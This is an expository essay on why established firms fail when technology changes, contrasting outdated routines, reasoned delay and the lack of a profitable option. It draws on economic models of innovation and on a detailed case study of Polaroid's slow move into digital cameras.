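# Why established firms fail when technology changes: outdated routines or reasoned choices

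## Technological change, routines and the rival explanations of failure

Incumbents are firms already established in a market when a new technology arrives, and entrants are firms that first appear in the market with that technology. Management scholars have studied contests between the two since the 1970s, mostly around technological discontinuities, which are changes large enough that some of what incumbents know or own loses its value.

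Incumbents have money, engineers, customers and often years of warning, yet many still lose their lead when technology changes. In the mid-1950s, vacuum tubes were a market of roughly $700 million, and RCA, Sylvania, Raytheon and Westinghouse were among its leading firms. The transistor then replaced the tube, and over the next four decades the industry's leadership changed almost completely. The tube makers were technically capable; RCA, for example, had one of the best electronics laboratories in the United States and made transistors itself. *Organisational Responses to Discontinuous Innovation* (2004) starts from the same puzzle, that entrants so often win despite incumbents' greater resources and experience, and looks for what allows some incumbents to survive.

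According to one group of explanations, established firms fail because they keep working in old ways after the conditions that made those ways successful have gone. According to another, managers understood the change well enough and had sound reasons to wait, or had no better option. The difference matters for preventing such failures, because new habits will not rescue a firm that never had a profitable move, and a better forecast will not help if staff carry on as before regardless.

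### Routines as a firm's memory

A routine is a way of working, learned from past success, that people repeat without deciding on it each time. The classic account is Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). The two economists wanted to replace the textbook model, in which a firm picks the best of many possible actions, with one closer to what people in firms actually do.

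They begin with individual skill. A skilled performance is a practised sequence of actions that usually works "given the context in which it normally occurs". The performer makes most of the small choices in it automatically and cannot fully explain them. A typist who types "through" without thinking has to slow down for "hguorht", though the letters are the same.

Manuals and files hold some of a firm's knowledge of how to make its product. Nelson and Winter argue that most of it lies in people who know their own jobs and which signals call for which actions. A signal might be a half-built car arriving at a station on the line, a hand gesture to a crane operator, or the last working day of the month. Much of the signalling uses a local dialect of part and customer names that newcomers cannot follow. Nobody needs to understand the whole process. Organisations "remember by doing", in Nelson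 and Winter's phrase, and the knowledge they stop using fades. A lathe operator, for example, has no reason to keep practising the machining of parts for a product the firm dropped three years ago. Drills can preserve unused skills, but they cost money and produce nothing. A firm in steady operation therefore knows how to do a narrow range of things very well, but knows little about how to do anything else.

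Routines also hold people back because they keep conflict in check. Nelson and Winter describe a settled routine as a truce over how hard people work, whose department gets the money and who gives way to whom. Its terms are mostly unspoken. A manager who proposes a sensible change may seem to be reopening the fight, and colleagues may rebuff even a harmless proposal in case it is meant to test them. This can make changes that look easy from outside impossible, even when everyone inside knows what the firm ought to do.

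Firms still innovate, but Nelson and Winter point out that they also search for new things in habitual ways. For example, a mechanical engineer looks for something to mechanise, and a chief executive who came up through finance tries different remedies from one who came up through production. New routines are largely recombinations of old ones. Nelson and Winter therefore make only a loose prediction that, as a first approximation, a firm will follow its past routines and, as a second, it will do something similar. They also say their account fits firms that make visibly the same goods for years better than it fits research laboratories or consultancies.

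Levitt and March (1988), reviewing research on how organisations learn, also treat routines as the basis of organisational behaviour. They describe people at work as mostly doing what seems appropriate to the situation, and calculating consequences less than economists tend to assume.

*Routines or Practices?* (2007), a post on the blog Organizations and Markets, complains that "routine" has no clear definition. Its meaning has drifted from written operating procedures to tacit habits that nobody designed, and scholars use it for anything stable about a firm. If a routine is whatever stays the same, then blaming a firm's failure to change on its routines is circular. To avoid this, an explanation has to identify a routine in how the firm designed, tested, sold or budgeted before the new technology came, and then trace its effect on what the firm did afterwards. *Applying organizational routines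 in understanding organizational change* (Becker, Lazaric and colleagues, 2005), which Nelson and Winter co-wrote, adds that some routines exist to produce change, so the presence of a routine is not by itself evidence of rigidity.

### Inertia, and when it hurts

In 1984, the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman gave a reason to expect many firms to be rigid. Customers, investors and employees prefer organisations that deliver consistent quality and can account for how they do it. To do this, an organisation must reproduce its structure from day to day, and the arrangements that let it do so also make it slow to change. Organisations without such arrangements fail more often. Over time, selection leaves a population of reliable and inert organisations, although nobody in them set out to be rigid.

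Hannan and Freeman call this structural inertia. By their definition, a firm is inert if it reorganises more slowly than its surroundings change, so the same firm can be quick enough in one decade and too slow in the next. They also argue that reorganising is itself dangerous, because for a while the firm loses the reliability that kept it in business. If they are right, staying the same may be safer, at least on average and before anyone knows which technological changes will matter.

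How much inertia harms a firm depends on the kind of technological change. Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson drew the standard distinction in 1986. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, a competence-enhancing change lets firms keep using their existing skills, knowledge and routines, and tends to strengthen the leading firms. When airlines moved from propellers to jets, for instance, they could still use most of what they knew about routes, schedules and passengers. A competence-destroying change makes existing skills of little use and opens the industry to newcomers.

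Tushman and Anderson tested the idea on airlines, cement makers and minicomputer manufacturers, and the patterns of entry and exit broadly supported it. But three industries is a small base, and only cement and minicomputers could show the contrast, because the airlines had no competence-destroying change. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access*, a later comparison of two discontinuities in cancer drug research, adds that the outcome depends on whether the incumbent can get access to the new knowledge, as well as on how much of its old knowledge loses value. Two firms may lose the same skills and fare quite differently if one of them can hire or learn what it now needs.

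### Executing an adaptation and pursuing a goal

Evolutionary psychology offers a more precise description of what routines are supposed to do. The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby wrote that individual organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors to reproduce. The organism carries the trait without having the aim of reproducing as much as possible, and it does not check the trait against that aim.

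Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) made the point familiar to people who write about AI, using the example of taste. Fifty thousand years ago sugar and fat were scarce, and a liking for them led people to the food they most needed. Today calories are cheap in rich countries and eating too many is harmful, but taste buds have not changed, and ice cream has more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors could have found. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* turns this into a test. If taste were aimed at fitness, a person with too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant. This does not happen, because selection acted on past generations and cannot adjust one person's taste to their current diet.

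Applied to firms, the idea is that a routine spread because it once made money, and people keep performing it where it no longer does. The comparison is useful but inexact in two ways. First, a firm employs people who can notice that the market has changed and reconsider the routine, which a taste bud cannot do. Second, a system that only executes instructions can still pursue a goal, as a chess program does when it finds winning moves in positions its programmers never saw. How far a firm's or program's behaviour follows its goal when circumstances change has to be established case by case.

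### Three explanations of the same delay

Adaptation lag is the time during which behaviour shaped by an old environment persists after that environment has changed. A firm that fails for this reason kept doing what had worked before. Reasoned delay means waiting or declining to change because, on the information available at the time, the firm expected that to be the most profitable choice. Such a decision can be sound and still turn out badly. The remaining possibility is that the firm had no profitable way to adopt the new technology. Its plant, skills and sales force may have been worth so little under that technology that it could not have recovered the cost of entering, early or late, and its best course was to take the remaining profit from the old business.

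Late entry is consistent with all three explanations. Suppose three makers of mechanical weighing scales each launch an electronic model six years after the first entrant, and each loses half its market.

- At one, engineers put every electronic prototype through a test devised for springs and levers, and rejected designs that customers would have liked.
- Managers at another saw in the first year that an early launch would mostly replace sales of their own scales (cannibalisation), weighed that against the value of keeping rivals out (pre-emption), and agreed to launch when the price of components fell below a set figure.
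- The last worked out that electronics companies would always be able to build the product more cheaply. It ran the old factory for cash and brought out an electronic scale only to please a few large customers.

Anyone who has only the launch dates and the market shares will see the same firm three times.

In *Putting choice in the spotlight to advance theory on organizational adaptation*, Carter (2020) reviewed the literature on incumbents and found that most studies relate a firm's characteristics before the change to its results long afterwards, leaving out the decisions in between. One study, for example, links financial strength and research capability before a discontinuity to return on assets after it. Carter separates a firm's capacity to adapt from its choices about whether, when and how to adapt, and argues that these choices have had far too little attention. There is a similar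 gap in the older theoretical debate, which O'Reilly and Tushman (2008) describe as being between those who hold that organisations can adapt and those who hold that they are inert and that selection replaces them. Both camps address whether a firm *can* change, but not whether changing would be profitable.

### Signs that tell them apart

Evidence from inside the firm can do better than launch dates. The table gives what each explanation would lead one to expect.

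| Sign | Adaptation lag | Reasoned delay | No profitable option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did managers see the change coming? | Either way | Yes | Usually yes |
| Did the firm spend on the new technology? | Anything from nothing to a great deal | Little, or enough to keep the option open | Little, or only enough to find out |
| How productive was the spending? | Less than entrants' | Much like entrants' | Results may be good, but no profit follows |
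| How did staff explain failures? | By assumptions taken from the old product | By revising the forecast | By the new market's prices and costs |
| What followed new information or incentives? | The old behaviour continued | The firm moved | The firm moved only if a profit became possible |

Whether managers knew about the new technology is the weakest of these signs, at least when they did know. Polaroid and Kodak both had digital imaging in their laboratories long before their film businesses collapsed. That alone rules out very little, because routines can persist even when managers know exactly what is coming.

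In a 1993 study of makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, the economist Rebecca Henderson distinguished between investing too little in a new technology and investing in it to little effect. An established firm might underinvest because of a sensible calculation about its existing sales. But a firm that spends heavily and gets less for its money than entrants do has evidently decided to compete, so a decision to wait cannot explain its failure. AcaWiki's summary of *Underinvestment and incompetence as responses to radical innovation* calls this lower return the more interesting of her results. Outdated routines are still not the only possible explanation for it, because poor returns can also come from missing knowledge that the firm had no way to acquire, as the cancer-drug comparison suggests.

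The way staff explained their failures can show whether old knowledge did active harm, as it does when engineers attribute a rival's success to something that mattered in the old product but does not matter in the new one. Only documents from the time can show this with any confidence, because managers looking back on a lost market have every reason to remember their choices as strategic.

The last sign, which comes closest to the lettuce test, is whether behaviour changes when prices, forecasts or rewards do. People who are waiting for a reason to change should change once they have one. Some delay is to be expected, because even a firm with no habits needs time to build a factory, and the time an entrant takes to do the same job is a fair measure of how much delay to allow. The truce is harder to classify. Suppose the forecast changes and everyone at head office believes it, but nothing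 happens because each division head is protecting a budget. Each of them may be acting reasonably in their own interest, but the firm is still keeping an arrangement that made sense under the old technology. That makes it a case of adaptation lag, but better information would not cure it, while changing what the division heads stand to gain might.

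## Economic and learning models of a late response

### What an incumbent gains by innovating

Economic models of innovation start from what a firm would gain by adopting a new technology. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow compared this gain for a monopolist safe from all competition and for an inventor who licenses a new production method to a competitive industry. The monopolist gains only the difference between its new and old profits, whereas the inventor has no old profit to give up. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, Gilbert (2006) credits the economist Jean Tirole with the usual name for this, the replacement effect.

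Suppose customers buy 100 − P units at price P, and each unit costs 60 to make. A monopolist maximizes its profit by charging 80, which sells 20 units and earns 400. If a new process cuts the unit cost to 50, the monopolist can charge 75, sell 25 units and earn 625, a gain of 225. In a competitive industry, the price is already 60 and sales are 40, so an inventor can charge producers the whole saving of 10 a unit and collect 400. If the process cut the unit cost to 10, the most profitable price would be 55, below the old cost of 60, so the old method would no longer limit the price. Arrow called such an innovation drastic. The inventor would then earn 2,025, while the monopolist would gain only 1,625 because it was already earning 400.

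Arrow's result assumes that nobody else can introduce an innovation that the monopolist turns down. It also applies more clearly to new production methods than to new products. Gilbert points out that a firm with both an old and a new product can sometimes sell them side by side and charge different customers different prices, which may make the new product worth more to an incumbent than to an entrant. The replacement effect is most reliable where the new product makes the old one obsolete.

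Gilbert himself had relaxed the assumption about entry in a 1982 paper with David Newbery. In their model, an incumbent and a challenger compete for a patent on the new technology, and whoever spends more on research wins it. Suppose the incumbent would earn 120 with the patent and 30 if the challenger won it, while the challenger would earn 60 by winning. The incumbent would then spend up to 90 to win, and the challenger only up to 60. The incumbent has more at stake because two competing firms together earn less than a monopolist. It should therefore move early to keep the challenger out, which is the pre-emption argument. The incumbent's advantage disappears if the innovation is drastic, because either firm would take the whole market by winning.

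This argument assumes that the biggest spender is certain to win and that the patent closes the only way into the market. If either of two patents would let a challenger in, the incumbent would have to pay a little over 60 for each, or over 120 in total, to protect a gain of 90, and pre-emption would no longer be worthwhile. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected to a further assumption, that the winner cannot sell the patent. If it can, a challenger that is better at research always wins, because it can sell the incumbent the patent it needs to protect its monopoly. Competition authorities might forbid that sale.

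Jennifer Reinganum's *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983) questions the assumption that research spending guarantees a discovery. In its model, spending more only raises the chance of one. Until somebody succeeds, the incumbent keeps earning its old profit. Spending a little less lowers its chance of winning but also tends to make that profit last longer. The challenger earns nothing in the meantime, so it has no such reason to go slowly. The incumbent therefore invests less than the challenger, and Reinganum concludes that it will win the patent less than half the time.

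That result holds for drastic innovations and some lesser ones. But Gilbert reports numerical examples in which the incumbent invests at more than twice the challenger's rate when the old technology remains a close substitute for the new. Uncertainty explains only part of the disagreement. Gilbert and Newbery replied that their model lets the incumbent commit to outspending the challenger, whereas in Reinganum's both choose their spending at the same time.

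Economic theory gives incumbents no general reason to respond late, because a firm that expects no rival has a reason to wait but one that is sure of losing its monopoly has a reason to hurry. Both motives can act on the same firm, and Igami (2013) later tried to measure them for disk drive makers in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*.

### A launch decision that turns on the chance of entry

A small example combines the two motives. An incumbent's old product earns 100. A new one would cost 40 to launch and would earn 120 if the incumbent owned it alone. Launching it keeps a rival out, but if the rival enters first, the incumbent is left with 30.

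Launching therefore pays 120 − 40 = 80. Waiting pays 100 if no rival enters and 30 if one does. If p is the chance of entry, waiting pays 100(1 − p) + 30p = 100 − 70p on average, which is more than launching pays when p is below 2/7, or about 0.29.

| Chance of entry (p) | Waiting pays | Launching pays | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | Wait |
| 0.2 | 86 | 80 | Wait |
| 2/7 | 80 | 80 | Either |
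| 0.6 | 58 | 80 | Launch |
| 1 | 30 | 80 | Launch |

The top row shows Arrow's protected monopolist, which turns down a product that would have sold better than its old one. The bottom row resembles Gilbert and Newbery's incumbent. If the new product earned 60 instead of 120, launching would earn the firm only 20, and it would do better to keep its 30 even if it knew that a rival was coming.

Suppose two firms both estimate p at 0.2. The first has good evidence for its estimate. The second made its estimate years ago, and the evidence now supports 0.6. Both make the same calculation and decide to wait. The first has a one in five chance of losing its market. The second has a three in five chance, and by waiting it gives up 22 on average. If the two kinds of firm were equally common, three quarters of those that waited and lost their markets would have had an outdated estimate. An observer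 who blamed every such loss on outdated beliefs would therefore be wrong about one firm in four.

Changing the incentives does not distinguish the two firms either. If the cost of launching fell to 30, launching would pay 90, and both firms would launch because both think waiting is worth 86. They behave differently only when news about rivals arrives and one firm revises its estimate while the other does not. A firm whose staff bring out a new product every six years out of habit would ignore both the news and the lower cost. A prompt response to prices therefore rules out a fixed habit of that kind, but it does not show that the firm's beliefs are up to date, because a firm can calculate correctly from an old estimate.

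The example assumes that the firm learns nothing by waiting and that a launch always keeps the rival out. Dropping either assumption would make waiting more attractive.

### Estimates that catch up slowly

How long an estimate stays out of date depends on how fast the firm revises it. Suppose that in each period the firm closes a fraction a of the gap between its estimate and what the evidence supports. The share of the original gap that remains t periods after a sudden change is (1 − a)^t. With a = 0.1, 90% of the gap remains after one period, 81% after two, and half after about 6.6.

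In the launch example, if the true chance of entry jumps from 0.2 to 0.6, the firm's estimate after two periods is 0.276, still just below 2/7, so it waits. After three periods the estimate is 0.308, and the firm launches. If 0.6 is the chance that a rival enters in each period, the chance that one has entered by then is 94%. A firm whose estimate had sunk to 0.02 during a long quiet spell before the change would need six periods to reach the same decision.

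Slow revision can still be sensible. Reports about rivals are often wrong, and a firm that reacts strongly to each one will keep launching products against competitors who never appear. If the errors in the reports are independent from one period to the next, they add more than six times as much variance to an estimate with a = 0.5 as to one with a = 0.1. A low value of a is therefore a good routine in a stable industry. It causes adaptation lag when the industry stops being stable and the firm keeps revising at the old pace.

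The formula cannot represent a firm that never catches up, because in it the gap always shrinks. Such a firm's difficulty must lie somewhere other than in the estimate.

### Searching among choices that interact

The maker of mechanical weighing scales in the earlier example sells them through its own service engineers and earns 10. Electronic scales would earn it 14, but only if sold through ordinary shops, because they need little servicing.

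| | Own service engineers | Shops |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical scales | 10 | 5 |
| Electronic scales | 6 | 14 |

A firm that changes one thing at a time, and keeps a change only if profit rises, will stay at a profit of 10. Switching only the product lowers profit to 6, and switching only the sales channel lowers it to 5. Its managers could have accurate results from every trial and still never discover that switching both raises profit to 14.

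Daniel Levinthal simulated this kind of problem in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (1997). Each simulated organisation has a set of attributes, and the effect of each attribute on performance depends on others. Mapping all the possible combinations as terrain, with height representing performance, gives a rugged landscape with many separate peaks. Organisations climb by making small changes to what they already do, and selection removes the weaker ones.

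Levinthal found that an organisation's form at its founding had a lasting effect on what it later became, because it influenced which peak the organisation reached. When the environment changed, tightly coupled organisations, whose attributes interact strongly, failed at high rates. Among these, survival was strongly associated with a successful "reorientation", a large change of form made all at once. Loosely coupled organisations needed this less because they could adapt through small changes.

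The simulation shows that lag can arise without anyone misreading the market. It does not show that such lag occurred in a given company, because the simulated firms have no forecasts and cannot weigh cannibalisation or pre-emption. Tight coupling is also compatible with reasoned delay. If changing the product and the sales channel together cost the scale maker 5, a manager who knew every payoff in the table would stay at 10, since switching would yield only 14 − 5 = 9. The simulation also omits the effect of rivals. In this kind of landscape, a combination is worth the same however many firms have already adopted it, whereas the pre-emption argument depends almost entirely on who adopts first.

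Real managers usually have some idea of what lies beyond the next small step. In 2000 Giovanni Gavetti and Levinthal gave their simulated firms a simplified picture of the landscape that covered only some of the choices affecting performance. A firm used the picture to pick a promising area and then searched within that area by trial and error. Suppose the scale maker's chief executive thinks only about the product and averages profit over the ways of selling it. The average is 7.5 for mechanical scales and 10 for electronic ones. The firm switches to electronic scales, earns only 6 for a while, and reaches 14 when it starts selling in shops.

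Gavetti and Levinthal found that even crude pictures were a powerful guide to search. Replacing one picture with another could also help a firm adapt, though the firm risked losing the know-how tied to the old one. A picture can also mislead. If electronic scales sold by the firm's own engineers earned 0 instead of 6, the average for electronic scales would fall to 7, and the same chief executive would keep the firm in mechanical scales, even though selling electronic scales the other way would still earn 14. In *The Value of Moderate Obsession*, a later model of search on rugged landscapes, each firm has a preferred direction and does best when it follows that direction only moderately.

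In simulations like these, the modeller decides how accurately a firm understands its situation. To explain a real failure, a researcher would need to know where managers got their beliefs about the situation and why they kept them.

### Incentives and knowledge that grow up together

Kaplan and Henderson (2005), in *Organizational Rigidity, Incentives and Technological Change*, argue that managers' beliefs about the business develop together with the rewards for acting on them. They start from a standard economic model of pay, in which employees can put effort into work the firm values or work that mainly benefits themselves. Managers cannot observe effort directly, so they reward signs of useful work. Most of these signs are too vague to write into an enforceable contract. An engineer who gives up nights and weekends because managers say "we'll take care of you" is relying on their record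 of keeping such promises.

In the standard model, a firm that needs a different kind of work can announce different rewards. Kaplan and Henderson see two obstacles to this after a radical change in technology. First, managers took years to learn what good work looks like in the old business, and they do not yet know what it looks like in the new one. Second, employees have never seen the firm reward the new kind of work, so they have little reason to trust its promise. They may even take the new rewards as a breach of their old understanding with the firm, which would damage the business that still makes the money.

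On this account, it can be impossible to tell whether a manager resists a new technology out of self-interest or outdated knowledge. A manager who rose by meeting operating targets has learned that the targets matter and that meeting them leads to promotion. Their objections to the new technology may be entirely sincere and also protect their career.

Shareholders may even have had good reason to want a chief executive with narrow beliefs. Kaplan and Henderson cite economic models in which employees work harder on new ideas if they can be sure which kind the chief executive will fund. A strong and limited vision gives them that assurance. The firm benefits from their extra effort in ordinary years, but is stuck with the limits of the vision when the technology changes.

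This makes incentives harder to use as a test. Employees who ignore a new bonus may be acting from habit, or they may doubt that the firm will pay it, and only evidence of what they believed at the time can distinguish the two. Kaplan's fieldwork in one firm informed the argument, but the paper mostly reinterprets earlier studies and does not test the idea on new data. Researchers could test its implication that new rewards without new beliefs, or new beliefs without new rewards, should achieve little.

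### Assets that favour the wrong version

Many incumbents spend heavily on a new technology and still end up with an inferior version of it. The replacement effect cannot explain this, because it predicts low spending. Wu, Wan and Levinthal (2014), in *Complementary Assets as Pipes and Prisms*, offer an explanation based on complementary assets, which are the other things a firm needs to profit from a technology, such as a sales force or a brand.

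In their model the new technology comes in two versions. One lets the incumbent keep using its complementary assets. The other does not, but customers are more likely to prefer it. Incumbent and entrant are equally good at research. The entrant has no such assets to protect, so it develops the version customers are more likely to prefer. The incumbent has to choose which version to develop and how much to spend on it.

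A simplified calculation shows why the incumbent might back the version that customers are less likely to prefer. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that customers will prefer the version that suits the incumbent's assets. Backing that version earns the incumbent 200 if they do and 20 if they don't, for an average of 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 20 = 74. Backing the other version earns 60 either way, because there the incumbent competes with the entrant on equal terms. The less likely version is therefore the better bet, even though seven times in ten it will earn less than the alternative and look like a mistake.

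Wu and colleagues find that the incumbent's choice of version depends on how valuable its assets are. An incumbent with few of them develops the likelier version, as the entrant does. With more, it switches to the version that preserves them, and as their value rises further it goes from spending less than the entrant to spending more. If customers then prefer the other version, the incumbent can outspend the entrant and still sell less. It leads regardless of which version customers prefer only if its stock of assets is very large. Better assets can therefore lead to a worse result. In one numerical illustration, the incumbent's market share drops sharply when it switches versions, which happens when its assets, if it could use them, would make its research worth about 1.2 times as much. Some incumbents with hardly any such assets also back the less likely version, to avoid competing head-on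 with the entrant.

One of the cases Wu and colleagues have in mind is National Cash Register (NCR), which made mechanical cash registers and had an extensive sales force. NCR entered computing in 1953 by buying Computer Research Corporation, one of the first computer companies. Computer Research had a machine that used binary arithmetic, which suited scientists. People at NCR's headquarters saw binary as an obstacle to selling to businesses, and a senior engineer recalled that talk of it "scared our salesmen". Under pressure from headquarters, Computer Research designed a decimal model.

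Wu and colleagues' model makes the low return on research spending in Henderson's 1993 test weaker evidence of adaptation lag. It shows that an incumbent with no technical handicap and no outdated routines could get such a return by choosing the version that suited its salesmen. Before treating poor returns as evidence of outdated routines, researchers would need project records showing which version the firm was developing and why.

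Wu and colleagues show that such a bet can be rational, but they claim only that NCR's managers may have reasoned this way. They accept that managers sometimes spend shareholders' money to prolong a position that cannot last. They also concede that their argument does not cover Kodak's early spending on electronic image sensors, which threatened to replace film. Their model treats the incumbent's assets as fixed, assumes the incumbent cannot license the technology it lacks, and ends after a single choice of version. It therefore cannot explain why a firm would keep developing its version after customers had clearly settled on the other. By then the uncertainty that justified the bet is gone, so adaptation lag is a more likely explanation.

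## Polaroid and the digital camera

To find out whether outdated beliefs held a firm back, a researcher has to establish what its managers believed and what the firm built as a result. Mary Tripsas and Giovanni Gavetti (2000) tried to do this in *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, an in-depth case study of how Polaroid, the American company that invented instant photography, responded to digital imaging. They quote managers on how the company made its money, and conclude that managers' beliefs steered it towards some of the skills it needed and away from others.

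### The film business

Edwin Land founded Polaroid in 1937 and began selling instant cameras in 1948. Polaroid's film developed in about a minute, while photographers using other film sent it to a laboratory and waited for the prints. From the late 1940s to the late 1970s sales grew by 23% a year and profits by 17%, according to Michael Davies's *Polaroid*, a set of slides on the study for a 2009 course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Kodak, whose business also depended on film, brought out an instant camera in 1976. Polaroid sued Kodak over patents, forced it out of the instant camera market by the mid-1980s and collected $925 million from it in 1991.

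Tripsas and Gavetti trace two beliefs to these decades of success. One was that long, expensive research leads to great products, which create their own market. Land wanted inventors to make "things that people didn't know they wanted until they were available", as Peter Buse recounts in *How Polaroid's deep faith in research helped lead to its downfall*, an excerpt from his 2016 history of the company. The SX-70 camera of 1972 took eight and a half years and $500 million to develop. It nearly crippled Polaroid before cheaper versions made the camera profitable. Polavision, an instant home-movie system launched in 1977, lost out to video and ordinary home-movie film, and Polaroid wrote off $68 million.

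The other belief was that photography companies make their money on film, not cameras. Managers compared the business to selling razors cheaply to sell blades. This matched Polaroid's accounts. In 1993 the company made little or nothing on cameras and good profits on film, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Polaroid Waits for Research Payoff*.

Instant photography was declining well before digital cameras went on sale to the public. An analyst in the Los Angeles Times' *Takeover Rumors Fly* estimated that Polaroid's yearly camera sales fell from about 7.3 million in the early 1980s to about 3.5 million in 1988. The analyst blamed high prices, better 35-millimetre cameras and shops that developed ordinary film in an hour.

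### Fifteen years of digital research

Polaroid's managers knew that electronic photography was coming. *The Polaroid Promise*, a business-history paper, says that when the company went bankrupt, reports blamed a failure to anticipate the digital revolution and adapt to it. The reports were wrong at least about the failure to anticipate it. In 1980 Polaroid applied for patents on a camera with a light-sensing chip and a screen on the back, where users could view a picture and choose to print, store or reject it. In 1981 it set up a research unit for electronic imaging. A 63-page report it commissioned in 1984 predicted that amateurs would view pictures on television screens and keep them on optical disks, with "optional hard copy output", meaning that they would print only the ones they wanted. By 1991 business magazines were printing the same forecast. Fortune's *THE NEW LOOK OF PHOTOGRAPHY*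 (1991) said that computers would replace film and darkrooms at some point in the decade.

Polaroid also spent heavily on digital imaging, which Davies puts at more than 40% of its research budget by 1989 and 66% by 1996. These shares include scanners, printers and medical equipment as well as digital cameras, so they do not show how much Polaroid spent on the cameras that eventually replaced its own product.

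In the mid-1980s the digital group worked on a camera with a built-in printer, under the name "printing in the field". Gavetti writes in *The Business Case For An Open Mind*, an essay for the Tuck School of Business, that neither the sensors nor the printing technology of the time was good enough. The group dropped the printer and built a digital camera with a resolution of about a million pixels, at or near the limit of what was then technically possible. Gavetti dates the working prototype to 1993 at the latest, and *Polaroid PDC-2000*, a page on the collectors' site Digitalkameramuseum, to 1992.

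Polaroid announced the finished camera, the PDC-2000, in March 1996, three or four years after the prototype. It stored 40 or 60 pictures, according to THE Journal's *Polaroid Unveils Digital Camera* (1996), and users transferred them to a computer. More than forty other firms were already selling digital cameras. Buse calls it Polaroid's first consumer digital camera, but Digitalkameramuseum describes it as a professional model, and at $3,000 to $5,000 it cost more than most households could afford.

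Meanwhile Polaroid was investing heavily in Helios, a laser printer for hospitals. Helios printed X-rays and other medical images on dry film in about 90 seconds, without chemical developing, and each machine cost about $50,000. Polaroid showed it to radiologists in 1989 and began shipping a small-format version in 1993. A version large enough for most X-ray work followed only in late 1995. It printed 34 films an hour, compared with 120 for a competing 3M machine, as Diagnostic Imaging reported in *Polaroid moves Helios forward as parent company restructures* (1996). In October 1996 Polaroid agreed to sell the rights to make and market Helios to Sterling Diagnostic Imaging.

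Nobody has published a reliable figure for what Helios cost. *Helios* (1999), a student project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, puts the investment at $1 billion. Its author relied on a survey and an inside contact at the factory that made the film, and could not get an interview with management. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the division that included medical imaging and graphic arts lost $190 million in 1995. Davies mentions digital losses of $120–130 million but does not say for which years. If the $1 billion is right, Helios cost slightly more than Kodak had paid in damages.

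According to Gavetti's essay, senior managers overruled the camera group and made it work on a digital X-ray machine that flopped. That machine, Helios, was actually a printer, and Polaroid had shown it in public at least three years before the camera prototype worked, so it cannot have begun as a replacement for a rejected camera. The camera project probably lost out to Helios in a competition for money and people.

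Polaroid's forecasts were ambitious. In 1993 its spokesman, Sam Yanes, told The Christian Science Monitor that photography made up 95% of the business and would fall to "not much more than 50 percent" in the next decade. He expected photography to grow by at most 3% a year and digital imaging by 9 or 10%. If Polaroid's own sales had grown at those rates, photography would still have made up about 91% of them after ten years. To reach an even split, the remaining 5% would have needed to grow by about 38% a year, so Polaroid must have been counting on winning a large share of other companies' markets. In 1997 more than 90% of its revenue still came from established products.

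### How beliefs could direct what a firm learns

Polaroid moved from film chemistry to electronic sensors quite well, though this should have been hard if firms mostly search close to what they already know. Tripsas and Gavetti therefore look for the obstacle in managers' beliefs about the business.

Roughly, they argue that managers who believed in large research projects were willing to pay for one in digital imaging, even though the science was new to the company. Polaroid's technical skills grew, because engineers who work on sensors for ten years become good at it. Selling digital cameras required other skills, such as finding out what customers wanted and bringing out new models quickly, and the company could acquire these only by paying people to practise them. In their account, managers who believed that all the profit was in film saw no reason to pay, because a digital camera uses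 none. As a result, Polaroid had an excellent laboratory but few products that sold.

The argument also explains which projects the company chose. "Printing in the field" would have consumed film or paper that Polaroid could sell. Helios needed Polaroid's own dry film, and the company built a factory in New Bedford, Massachusetts, to make it. Polaroid delayed the megapixel camera, which needed nothing more from the company once a customer had bought it. In Gavetti and Levinthal's simulations, a simplified picture guides firms' search in much the same way.

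However, a firm with accurate beliefs might have made the same choices. Polaroid's film factories, film patents and reputation for instant prints were complementary assets. From Wu and colleagues' model, one would expect a firm with these assets to prefer products that need refills, even if its beliefs were not outdated. Which explanation is right depends on whether managers had good grounds for their beliefs and whether they revised them when those grounds changed.

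### What new managers changed

Some people at Polaroid disagreed with the view that profit lay in film. According to Gavetti, the digital group thought digital cameras were the future and did not care that they generated no film sales. The group could not act on this belief because senior managers controlled the budget.

In 1995 the board appointed Gary DiCamillo, Polaroid's first chief executive from outside the company. He soon froze new research spending on medical imaging and graphic arts while he reviewed those businesses. In February 1996 he reorganised the company, and seven senior officers left, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Polaroid to Split Into Three; Seven Officers Will Depart*. The PDC-2000 came out the next month, and Helios was up for sale by the autumn. In 1998 Polaroid was preparing a digital camera based on technology from the chipmaker Intel. Within a few years,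 the company had lost its faith in long in-house research. That faith may have been weakening before DiCamillo arrived, since his predecessor had announced in 1993 that Polaroid would never again spend so many years and so much money on a single camera.

The belief about film lasted longer. In May 2001 DiCamillo presented two new printing technologies, Opal and Onyx, as the company's future. "There's very little profit in selling cameras," he said, according to InternetNews's *Opal, Onyx Spell Future for Polaroid*. He expected the profit in digital imaging to come from "consumables" and infrastructure. He had not spent his career in instant film, so the company's decades of success cannot have shaped his views as they shaped his predecessors'. He may have absorbed the belief from colleagues, or from accounts in which film paid for everything else. Or he may have examined the camera business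 and found that the old managers had been right.

### Were they right about cameras?

Much of the later evidence supports them. By 2001 Polaroid was selling many digital cameras, and InternetNews ranked it second to Sony. Most were cheap, basic models, and competition kept margins low. *The Polaroid (not quite defunct)*, an unsigned copy of what appears to be a press article from about that time, says Polaroid made a slim profit on them when analysts said nobody else was making any. The text is a weak source, but it is consistent with what happened across consumer electronics. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline*, a retired Panasonic executive explains that digital products built from standard modules became commodities, and that even Panasonic and Sony lost their advantage. Hundreds of companies were able to enter the imaging business.

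This does not settle what Polaroid would have earned by launching in 1993, when it had far fewer rivals and its camera was close to the best available. An early start might have brought several good years, or just a few thousand sales at a price only professionals would pay.

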